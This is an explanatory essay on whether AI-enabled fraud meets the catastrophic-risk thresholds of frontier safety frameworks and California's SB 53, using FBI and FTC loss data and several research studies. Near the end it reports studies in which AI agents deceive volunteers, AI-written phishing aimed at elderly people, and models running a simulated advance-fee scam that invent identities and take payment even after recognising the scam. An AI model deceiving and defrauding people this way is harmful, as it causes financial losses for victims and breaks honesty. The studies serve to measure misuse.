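# Can Widespread AI-Enabled Fraud Count as a Catastrophic Risk?

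## What does it mean to call a loss catastrophic?

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which the offender uses artificial intelligence (AI), for instance to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, invent a dating profile or keep thousands of conversations going at once. In AI governance, developers of the most capable models and the legislators who have begun to regulate them use "catastrophic risk" for the dangers that bring the strictest duties. They often define it by a number of deaths or a sum of money. Some documents use "severe harm" or "systemic risk" for much the same purpose. The usual examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Fraud costs its victims a great deal of money every year, but the total comes from a very large number of separate losses, so it doesn't fit the definitions easily. Whether it can still count as catastrophic depends partly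 on facts about fraud and partly on what the definitions are for.

### The vocabulary of fraud

- Fraud is taking money, property or information from people by deceiving them.
- A scam, in everyday speech, is a fraud in which the offender talks the victim into handing the money over.
- Phishing, in the definition of the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), is the use of unsolicited emails, texts or calls, supposedly from a legitimate company, to ask for personal details, financial details or passwords.
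- In an investment scam, the offender uses false information to get people to invest, usually with a promise of large returns at little risk.
- In an impersonation scam, the offender poses as someone the victim trusts or obeys, such as an official, a support technician, a chief executive or a grandchild in trouble.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects complaints from the public, has no single category for impersonation. It puts a scammer posing as a tax inspector under government impersonation, one posing as a technician under tech support, and one posing as a grandchild under confidence and romance fraud.

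Real cases mix these forms. In the cryptocurrency investment scams that the FBI describes, the offender often makes first contact by text message, social media or a dating app. The offender then moves the conversation to a messaging service and introduces a fake trading platform, where the victim sees fake profits and is encouraged to invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the offender demands taxes and fees, then disappears. Organized criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes, using trafficked people as forced labor. Each victim therefore loses savings separately, at a different time and after a different conversation, but many may be victims of the same organization.

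The FBI calls such scams "often devastating", and someone who has lost a pension could fairly call the loss "catastrophic". But AI developers and legislators use that word to mean harm to many people or a very large financial loss, so a loss that ruins a household can still fall far short of their definition.

### Frontier models and frontier frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 (usually called SB 53) defines the term more exactly. According to the archive copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can calculate that number in advance but can learn what the model can do only by testing it. The act's duties do not cover models below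 this threshold, which the legislature left for possible later laws. This matters for fraud because a voice-cloning tool or a small text model may be good enough for a scammer.

A frontier framework is a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks, and for what it will do when a model reaches a danger level. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such rules, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve companies had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment of general-purpose AI, also lists at least twelve, more than double the number a year earlier.

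Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer begins with a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The developer then sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before that path became a real danger. It tests whether its models reach the threshold, typically during training, before release and after release. If a model does, the developer must add safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy), and others stop users from accessing the dangerous capability.

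OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which METR quotes at length, sets the "High" threshold for biology at the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI will not release a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, where the model could, for example, help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union, adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

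METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development.

These procedures apply only to dangers that the framework covers, and the severity threshold determines which those are. A severity threshold is the amount of harm, in deaths or dollars, above which a framework or a law treats a risk as severe or catastrophic. A capability threshold, by contrast, concerns what a model can do. The severity threshold comes first. If a developer decides that some kind of harm falls below it, the framework gives the developer no reason to write a capability threshold for that harm, test for it or hold back a release because of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares the safety practices of AI companies, found that even the newer and fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical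 thresholds.

### What the law adds

SB 53 makes part of this voluntary practice mandatory. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. If a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, they must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

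These are mostly duties to explain. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill (2025) called it "a very light-touch approach" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Under the California system, a halt therefore comes from the company's own framework, and the state holds the company to what it has published. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, which John Bailey describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

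Calling a loss catastrophic may soon have more serious consequences. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 18 press release from the Governor of California's office, announced recommendations that are not yet law. Under them, the state itself would set baseline standards, companies would have to undergo independent testing, incident reporting would widen, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

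*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the act as a way to generate evidence. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose what they find, and keeps the means to check. The act therefore doesn't generate this evidence for harms outside its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that learned scammers found its new model very useful would have no duty under these provisions to assess the losses or tell the state about them.

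Fraud is a crime whatever tools the offender uses, whether or not it counts as a catastrophic risk. The Governor of California lists fraud and deepfakes among the subjects of the state's AI laws, separately from frontier-model safety. Calling a risk catastrophic means the developer has to look for it before release, whereas with an ordinary harm much of that work falls to the police, banks and victims afterwards.

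### A year's total and a single event

Road accidents kill people in any large country almost every day, usually a few at a time. They kill far more people in a year than any one air crash, yet hardly anyone would call a typical day on the roads a catastrophe. An air crash can kill everyone on board within minutes. Its death toll is a loss per event, while the figure for road deaths is a yearly total over many largely unrelated events. Governments take both seriously but respond differently. They reduce the yearly total with speed limits, seat belts and driving tests, and don't hold a national inquiry into each collision. After an air crash, investigators go to the site, and regulators may ground every aircraft of the same type.

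Fraud, like road accidents, is a diffuse harm. It consists of many separate losses, each small compared with the total, spread over many victims and a long time. Some severity thresholds, however, have a single-incident rule, under which only harm from one incident counts towards the threshold.

The property threshold in California's law is $1 billion from a single incident. For 2025, people reported about $21 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI, including $893 million in complaints that mention AI. Neither figure can be compared directly with the threshold, because both are totals for a year rather than losses from one incident.

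The difference is simple to write down. Let L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ be the separate losses in a year, and let S be the severity threshold. Someone who goes by the yearly total adds up all the losses and checks whether

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ > S.

Under a single-incident rule, losses are catastrophic if those from any one incident total more than S. The same losses can therefore pass or fail the test depending on how we group them into incidents. Suppose two million people lose $1,000 each in a year, for a total of $2 billion. If each victim counts as a separate incident, the largest loss from one incident is $1,000. If one gang defrauded them all and its whole operation counts as one incident, the largest loss is $2 billion.

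So a single-incident rule also needs an aggregation rule, which determines which separate losses to add together and count as one incident. For fraud, an incident could be one payment, one victim's losses, one gang's campaign, or everything that offenders did with one AI model. The last option most favors the view that fraud is catastrophic, but it is also the furthest from the ordinary meaning of "incident."

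### Size, cause and form

People arguing about whether AI-enabled fraud is catastrophic tend to conflate three questions: whether the total loss is large enough, whether AI caused it, and whether it counts as one event or many. The loss attributable to AI is the part that would not have happened without it. This may be much smaller or larger than the amount reported in complaints that mention AI, because victims can mention AI that made no difference or fail to notice AI that did.

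A yes to one of these does not settle the others, as some invented cases show.

| Case | More than $1 billion? | Due to AI? | One event? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated gangs take $5 billion in a year with old telephone scripts | Yes | No | No |
| An offender clones a daughter's voice and gets $9,000 from her father, who would not have paid a stranger | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief uses a stolen password to empty one exchange of $2 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
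| Unrelated offenders use one AI model to take $1,000 each from two million people who would have seen through a clumsier scam | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI agent drains $2 billion from one bank overnight | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Single thefts on this scale happen. In February 2025 the FBI held North Korea responsible for a $1.5 billion hack of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. A loss like that meets the definitions' requirements for size and form, so the remaining question is whether AI caused it. The case with two million victims is the hard one for the definitions. The loss is as large as in the bank robbery and AI played as large a part in causing it, so form is the only basis for treating the two cases differently.

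The questions of size, cause and form are connected. To judge whether the total loss is large enough, we first have to decide whether to count all fraud or only the part attributable to AI (cause), and whether to count a year, a campaign or a payment (form). But each question needs different evidence. Size can be estimated from crime statistics. Cause requires a comparison with what offenders could have done without AI. Form depends partly on how a court or a company would read the word "incident", and partly on whether the word should be in the definition at all, which statistics can't be used to decide.

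The word "risk" adds a further complication because it refers to harm that may still happen. SB 53 concerns a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm, and a frontier framework concerns what a model could do after its release. The FBI's figures cover money that victims have already lost to offenders who used the tools of 2025. A developer can use those figures as evidence, but it has to estimate how much harm a new model would add. A small loss attributable to AI last year does not show that the next model is safe to release, since that model may be better at deception and cheaper to run. If offenders reached a large total with scripts and telephones, that total does not show that the next model would make fraud much worse.

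## How much do people lose to fraud?

The FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keep the main records of fraud losses in the United States. Both add up the losses that victims report to them. Most victims report to neither agency, so several estimates of the actual loss scale up the reported total. The reported figures are fairly solid, but the estimates depend heavily on a guess about how often people with very large losses report them.

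### What the FBI counts

IC3, the FBI's complaint center, opened in 2000 and now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day. The FBI says its analysts review complaints "as appropriate", give each one a single crime type and enter an adjusted loss. They remove duplicate losses as far as they can when someone files twice, and convert foreign currency when possible. The figures start from victims' own accounts and can change as investigations proceed. Because each complaint gets only one crime type, a cryptocurrency investment scam that begins on a dating app could be counted under romance or investment, but not both.

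IC3 recorded 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for 2025. The losses were 26% higher than in 2024 and three times the 2021 figure. These totals cover ransomware, stolen data and harassment as well as fraud. The FBI classifies 452,868 of the complaints (45%) and $17.7 billion of the losses (85%) as cyber-enabled fraud. The category's boundary is a little odd. The FBI lists extortion among the five most common types of cyber-enabled fraud, although extortion works by threat rather than deception. Phishing isn't on that list even though it drew more complaints than any other crime type in 2025, so the FBI must count it elsewhere.

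These are the main types of fraud for 2025, with a mean worked out from the FBI's totals:

| Crime type | Complaints | Reported loss | Mean per complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech and customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
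| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 million | $8,900 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |

In business email compromise, the offender breaks into or imitates an email account that a company trusts to redirect a payment. Investment scams make up almost half of all fraud losses, and about $7.2 billion of that involved cryptocurrency. Losses to these scams are also growing fast, up from a reported $4.6 billion in 2023. Losses to government impersonation nearly doubled in one year.

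People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints and reported losing $7.7 billion, 59% more than in 2024. They accounted for about 20% of all complaints and 37% of all losses, though both shares could be higher because people don't have to give their age. Older people lose more partly because they have more wealth. Novak (2026) points out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* that Americans between 62 and 80 hold about 51% of the nation's wealth.

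### Why the average misleads

Dividing $17.7 billion by 452,868 complaints gives a mean loss of about $39,000 per fraud complaint. Most victims lose far less than that, because a small number of enormous losses pull up the mean.

In its yearly report to Congress on older consumers, the FTC (2025) counted 109,580 reports from people over 60 who had lost money to fraud in 2024. They lost nearly $2.4 billion in total, a mean of about $22,000, but the median loss was $900. The 5% who lost more than $100,000 accounted for 68% of the money.

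The average loss also depends on whether it includes reports from people who lost nothing. About 74% of the fraud reports from older people involved no loss, because the person had spotted the scam in time. Including those reports lowers the mean from about $22,000 to under $6,000. The FBI's published average for all internet crime, $20,699, is based on every complaint, including any in which nobody lost money.

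The pattern holds across all ages. Of the people who reported a loss to the FTC in 2024, 13% had lost $10,000 or more, and they accounted for 93% of the money lost. Most of the money comes from people who lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the typical victim loses hundreds.

Most victims in the real data lost small sums, which make up very little of the total. A minority, who may have lost their savings, account for most of the money. The losses are therefore less evenly spread than in the invented case of two million victims who lose $1,000 each. Even so, a $1 million loss is a thousandth of California's $1 billion threshold, so each person's loss is still small under a single-incident rule.

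### The FTC's total, and why it overlaps with the FBI's

The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, keeps a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. It holds reports that people file directly with the agency and reports from nearly 180 other sources, including state attorneys general, Microsoft and Western Union. According to the FTC's written testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), consumers submitted 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion.

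In March 2025, the FTC announced that reported fraud losses for 2024 totaled $12.5 billion, but its later report on older consumers gives about $12.8 billion. Reported losses therefore rose by 27% or 24% in 2025, depending on which 2024 figure is used. They have risen by nearly 430% since 2020, which the FTC attributes largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

Investment scams account for about half of the losses in both the FTC's and the FBI's data. The FTC puts these losses at $7.9 billion. Imposter scams are the most commonly reported kind of fraud, with more than a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses in 2025.

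The two totals overlap, because IC3 contributes reports to the FTC's database and victims can also complain to both agencies separately. We don't know the size of the overlap, so we can say only that the combined reported loss for 2025 was less than $36.8 billion, the sum of the two totals, and at least $20.9 billion, which it would be if the FBI had already recorded everything in the FTC's total.

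The totals also cover different things. The FTC tracks fraud against consumers, while IC3 also takes complaints from businesses and complaints about crimes that don't involve deceiving the victim, such as the theft of a database. Small differences in method can have large effects too. For people over 60, the FBI's 2025 figure is $7.7 billion and the FTC's is about $3 billion. In its previous report, the FTC said that its breakdown by age leaves out IC3's data because the two agencies record age ranges differently. It also said that only 45% of its fraud reports gave an age.

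### From reported loss to actual loss

The FTC calls the losses in its database the "tip of the iceberg", and has tried to estimate the rest. The idea is simple. If people who lose a certain amount report it one time in fifty, then every reported dollar stands for fifty lost. Because the chance of reporting probably depends on the size of the loss, the FTC sorts losses into bands. Let Rᵢ be the reported loss in band i, and let pᵢ be the share of losses in that band that reach the database. Then

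estimated actual loss = R₁/p₁ + R₂/p₂ + … + Rₙ/pₙ.

The reported losses are known, so estimates of total losses depend on the reporting rates. The FTC draws on two studies for these rates. In one, K. B. Anderson analyzed several FTC surveys and found that 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. But the frauds in those surveys were mostly small, with a median loss of $100 in the 2017 round.

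In the other study, Devesh Raval took nine companies that the FTC had already pursued, identified the affected customers from the case records, and looked for each one in the complaint database. This test is more direct because it doesn't rely on people remembering whether they complained. He found complaints from 2.0% of customers in cases with an average loss below $1,000, and from 6.7% in cases with an average loss above that. The average loss was under $10,000 in all nine cases.

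The FTC uses Raval's rates to make a high estimate and a low one for 2024. The calculation is short enough to set out in full:

| Size of loss | Reported loss | Reporting rate, high estimate | Actual loss, high estimate | Reporting rate, low estimate | Actual loss, low estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 2.0% | $7.7 billion | 2.0% | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 6.7% | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | $11.8 billion |
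| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | $176 billion | 100% | $11.8 billion |
| All losses | $12.8 billion | | $195.9 billion | | $31.3 billion |

(The totals are the FTC's, and the columns don't quite sum to them because of rounding.)

The two estimates differ by about $165 billion, all of it from the last band. For the high estimate, the FTC assumes that people who lose $10,000 or more report at the same rate as people in Raval's cases, most of whom had lost far less. For the low estimate, it assumes that they all report. If half of these large losses reach the database, the total is about $43 billion, and if a quarter do, it is about $67 billion.

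Neither extreme is very plausible. The FTC calls the low estimate "very conservative", and some evidence suggests that not everyone with a large loss complains. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacts apparent victims of cryptocurrency investment scams. Of the 3,780 people it notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed. They can't report a loss until they find out, and many of the largest losses come from these scams.

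On the other hand, a 6.7% reporting rate looks too low for the largest losses. Raval's rate more than tripled between the cases with smaller losses and those with larger ones, and it probably keeps rising, since someone who has lost a house has much more reason to contact the authorities than someone who has lost $1,500. Another problem is that Raval measured the share of customers who report, while the FTC's formula needs the share of lost dollars that are reported. If people with bigger losses report more often within each loss band, the share of dollars is higher than the share of customers, and the high estimate is too high.

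However, the FTC builds many of its cases with the help of complaints, so customers of the nine companies may have complained more than most fraud victims. If so, the true complaint rates for ordinary fraud would be lower than Raval's, and the true losses would be higher. Any judgment based on these arguments will be a guess until somebody repeats Raval's analysis with large losses.

The FTC's newest report on older consumers, from October 2026, gives a similarly wide range. People over 60 reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, and the high estimate of their actual losses is $119.5 billion. News accounts differ slightly on the low estimate. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) gives $13.3 billion, and Novak gives $13.5 billion. A year earlier, the range was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. To get figures for one age group in that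 earlier report, the FTC also had to assume that victims who left out their age were as likely to be over 60 as victims with similar losses who gave it.

### The multiplier of seven

The July 2026 update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion in 2025, or $125.6 billion for fraud alone. The federation, a consumer advocacy organization, started from a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, in which about 14% of financial fraud victims had reported it to law enforcement. It then multiplied the $20.877 billion in losses reported to IC3 by 7.1, which is about one divided by 0.14.

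The federation calls this choice conservative because some studies find reporting rates of 4% or 5%, which would mean multiplying reported losses by 20 to 25, for a total above $400 billion. The rate is conservative as an average, but the larger problem is that the federation applies it to everyone. As the FTC's calculation shows, the total depends almost entirely on how often people report large losses, while a survey average mostly reflects people with small losses. If people who lose $100,000 report more than 14% of the time, the federation's estimate of $148.2 billion is too high.

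The survey question also covered reports to law enforcement in general. Some victims go to the local police and never file with IC3, which would make the right multiplier larger than 7.1. The federation applies the same multiplier to business email compromise, turning $3 billion into $21.6 billion, but a survey of individuals is weak evidence of how often companies report. These errors partly offset one another, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

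The federation's method gives about $118 billion for 2024, which falls within the FTC's range of $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion for the same year. This is weak support for the method, because the range is so wide that almost any reasonable multiplier would give a figure within it.

The federal government has no agreed estimate of how much people lose to fraud. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that agencies develop a government-wide estimate and a common definition of scams. The FBI disagreed with those recommendations.

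The uncertainty hardly matters if the question is only whether a year's fraud exceeds $1 billion, because the reported loss alone is many times that. It matters a great deal if the question is whether AI-enabled fraud exceeds $1 billion. Suppose that AI were responsible for 1% of all fraud losses in 2024. The loss from AI would be about $313 million on the FTC's low estimate and almost $2 billion on its high estimate. Which estimate is closer depends on how often people with large losses report them.

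All of these estimates mainly cover the United States. IC3 also accepts complaints from abroad, and in 2025 people in more than 200 countries reported losses totaling almost $1.6 billion. But only 4,106 complaints came from the United Kingdom and 2,069 from Australia, far too few to measure fraud in either country. The worldwide loss must be larger than the American loss, but we can't tell from IC3's data by how much.

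### What the totals leave out

Victims get some of the money back. The FBI's IC3 has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds before the offender can move them on. In 2025 it acted in 3,900 cases, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that offenders had tried to take. Recovery depends partly on speed and luck. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. Its bank was able to recall the money because the IC3 team had flagged the same account a month earlier, after a fraud against an elderly home buyer in Missouri.

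The recoveries are small compared with total losses, though. The frozen money equals about 3% of the losses reported to IC3, so subtracting all of it would still leave more than $20 billion, and freezing money does not by itself return it to victims. Only 642 of the 3,900 cases involved people over 60. Banks froze $33 million in those cases, while people over 60 reported losing $7.7 billion overall.

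Other entries are too large or too small for reasons other than victims staying silent. In a recovery scam, an offender approaches someone who has already lost money to a scam and offers to get it back for a fee. IC3 received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $1.4 billion, but the FBI warns that this total may include what the victims lost in the original scam. Figures for business losses tend to be too low. IC3 recorded $32 million in losses from ransomware, which locks a company's computers until the company pays. That figure usually leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of repairs, and some companies don't report an amount.

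Dollar losses are also a poor measure of suffering. IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions in 2025 about sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish intimate images of the victim. The losses in its breakdown by age come to about $44 million, or about 0.2% of the year's total. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 of the submissions and lost $1.3 million, a little over $100 each on average, which does not reflect the harm to a frightened teenager. The FBI referred 38 of the investment scam victims it notified through Level Up for suicide intervention. IC3's loss figures also leave out the harm to the trafficked workers in the scam compounds.

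In another respect, the totals overstate the loss to society. A fire that destroys a $1 billion factory leaves the world $1 billion poorer, but when scammers steal $1 billion, they still have most of the money and will spend it. Economists call this a transfer. Fraud also causes less visible losses. It uses up the labor that goes into running the scams and the money that banks and households spend on protecting themselves, and it prevents honest business by making people distrust unfamiliar sellers. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, makes a version of this last point in an FTC announcement, arguing that fraud undermines the truthful information on which markets depend.

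None of the agencies tries to separate wealth transferred to criminals from wealth destroyed, and whether one should depends on whose losses count. When a criminal enterprise in Southeast Asia takes money from a retired teacher in Ohio, the money still exists, but the teacher has lost all of it and the United States has lost most of it. A government that sets a threshold to protect its own residents therefore has good reason to count the full amount.

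## How much of that loss is due to AI?

The FBI's report for 2025 is its first to count complaints about AI. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of the year's complaints and 4% of its losses. These figures show how often AI comes up in complaints, but not how much of the loss AI caused. Estimating that would also require knowing how many scams involve AI without the victim knowing and how much more money scams take in because of AI, and there is little evidence on either.

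### What the FBI's label means

These are the AI-related figures for some of the main crime types, with AI's share of all reported losses of each type worked out from the FBI's totals:

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related loss | Share of all losses of that type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
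| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

Investment scams made up 71% of the AI-related losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses, about $352 million.

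The FBI's full breakdown by crime type doesn't account for 8,868 AI-related complaints and $95 million in losses. Each complaint is supposed to have exactly one crime type, but the AI-related complaints listed by type total only 13,496, with losses of about $799 million. The FBI doesn't explain the difference.

IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. It adds this descriptor to the crime type for tracking purposes. The definition doesn't require an analyst to establish that the offender used AI, let alone that AI caused the loss.

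The label can miss a lot. Someone who has texted an attentive stranger for three months has no good way to tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages. But a father who wired money after hearing his daughter's voice will learn that she never called, and may suspect a clone. So the label probably catches voice cloning more reliably than AI-written text. Even so, the FBI counts only a little over $5 million in reported losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a loved one in trouble.

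The definition can also include losses that AI didn't cause. It would cover a complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from an AI trading robot, even if the offender used no AI. It would also cover a complaint from a victim who wrongly guessed that a chatbot had written a stilted email, and one about an offender who did use a chatbot to write to an accountant, but the accountant would have paid anyway.

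The FBI reports more than $8 billion in investment losses, of which $632 million had a reported link to AI, and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the two numbers, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

### The attributable part

Let L be the money lost in scams that involve AI, and let m be the factor by which AI multiplies the takings of those scams. Without AI, the same offenders would have taken L/m, so

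attributable loss = L − L/m = L × (1 − 1/m).

If AI doubles the takings, half of the loss is attributable to it. If AI adds only a tenth, about 9% is.

For L, the lowest candidate is the $893 million that victims reported. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), a press release, gives a higher one of $6.3 billion for the same year. That is an estimate for 2025 and not a forecast, and it matches the FBI's figure multiplied by the federation's usual factor of about seven for unreported losses. Two values of m give a sense of the range:

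| Loss in scams involving AI | Attributable loss if m = 1.5 | Attributable loss if m = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $893 million (reported) | $298 million | $596 million |
| $6.3 billion (federation's estimate) | $2.1 billion | $4.2 billion |

The loss attributable to AI cannot exceed L. If L is $893 million, the attributable loss stays below $1 billion however much AI helps fraudsters. If L is $6.3 billion, AI needs to raise fraudsters' takings by only 19% for the attributable loss to pass $1 billion. The correction for unreported losses therefore matters more here than any plausible disagreement about how well AI persuades people.

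The federation's $148.2 billion total already includes the $6.3 billion that the press release describes as an addition, because the AI label applies to complaints that the FBI has already counted under a crime type. The factor of seven adjusts for victims who never went to the authorities, but not for those who reported the fraud without knowing that AI was involved. On the other hand, the factor is probably too high for losses this large, which average about $40,000.

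An offender's takings are the number of people contacted, times the share who pay, times the average payment. AI could increase m by raising any of these. A model that persuades no better than a person but lets the offender contact three times as many people gives m = 3. One that contacts ten times as many people but persuades only a fifth as large a share of them to pay gives m = 2. An experiment that compares success rates therefore measures only one part of m and can miss the part that AI changes most.

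AI can also change a scam without changing m. If a gang replaces its workers with a chatbot and takes the same amount of money, its profits rise but the loss attributable to AI is zero. If an AI-assisted scammer empties an account that another scammer would have emptied a month later, the formula counts a loss that AI only brought forward.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

The most direct evidence on older victims comes from Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*. Working with Reuters journalists, they recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and sent each of them one to three AI-written phishing emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link.

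Nobody in the trial received phishing emails written by a person, so the result can't be turned into a value of m. AI added nothing to persuasion if emails written by people would also have caught 11%, but it nearly tripled the success rate if they would have caught 4%. The trial also doesn't show how many of the volunteers who clicked would have gone on to type in a card number, because the link took them straight to a page that explained the study. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which the researchers think may have made them more cautious than usual.

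*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails with phishing emails from the collection of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Participants rated the AI-written ones less suspicious. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personalized ones tended to raise less suspicion (a rank correlation of −0.49). This suggests that much of the advantage comes from fitting the email to its target. A patient human could do that too, by reading the target's social media pages, but not for thousands of targets a day. So part of AI's advantage is volume, which ratings of single emails don't measure.

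Ratings also don't show what people do with a message in a crowded inbox. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey whose participants knew they were judging simulated phishing, acknowledges that it can't estimate how often real attacks succeed. It describes earlier findings on the persuasiveness of AI-written phishing as mixed.

### A week of conversation

Long investment scams depend on trust more than on any single message. The closest experiment to them is in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and had each of them text with two partners for seven days. One partner was a person and the other an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were people. Both partners followed a plan the researchers had drawn from real scammers' playbooks, without the romance.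 On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 22 people who finished, 46% did what the AI agent asked and 18% did what the human asked. The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more than the human (p = 0.007) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Several praised it as a good listener.

The ratio of the two compliance rates is about 2.5. If scams worked the same way, 60% of the money lost would be due to AI. But there are several reasons not to apply that figure to scams. The rates reflect ten people complying with the AI and four with the human partners, so if three of the ten had said no, the ratio would have been 1.75. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have had more use for one than the other. The human partners were university employees with six hours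 of training who chatted as part of their regular work. As Gressel and colleagues say, real scammers have months of practice and are often working under threat, so they would probably do better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending someone your savings.

Still, the trial gives some reason to think that m is above 1 for the trust-building part of a scam. It shows at least that an AI agent could keep up a false identity for a week with people who did not know they might be talking to an AI.

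### Advice and labor

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reached a more reassuring result. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. They split each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and asked each model for help with every stage. Another model graded the answers on a six-point scale that the researchers developed with law enforcement and policy experts.

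In 20,088 evaluations, the models refused or gave only generic information 88.5% of the time (a score of one or two for "actionability"). Only 5.6% of the answers scored four or more, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately. On a second scale, 67.5% of the answers offered no more than a basic web search would. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models provide "relatively minimal uplift" unless the user makes extensive efforts to get around the safeguards.

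The two studies measure different things, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the week-long trial. Mai and colleagues measured advice, which may help a scam compound little because it already has scripts, training courses and managers who know the business. A compound does use a lot of labor, which the AI agent supplied. The AISI study also had no human victims, and it relied on experts to judge what a web search would turn up instead of testing it. Its models are also old now, with the newest dating from the autumn of 2025.

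A more recent study, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), tested whether models will run a scam themselves. Squire gave ten current models the role of a seller who offers free patio furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The instructions didn't use the word "scam" and included no trick for getting around safeguards. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded.

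The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. xAI's Grok refused every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly agreed to take payment on delivery, which protected the buyer. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. Only the guarded buyers, who wanted some proof of the seller's identity, resisted much, and several models overcame their resistance by inventing a name or phone number. In 133 conversations, the seller recognized that the arrangement might be a scam and took the money anyway.

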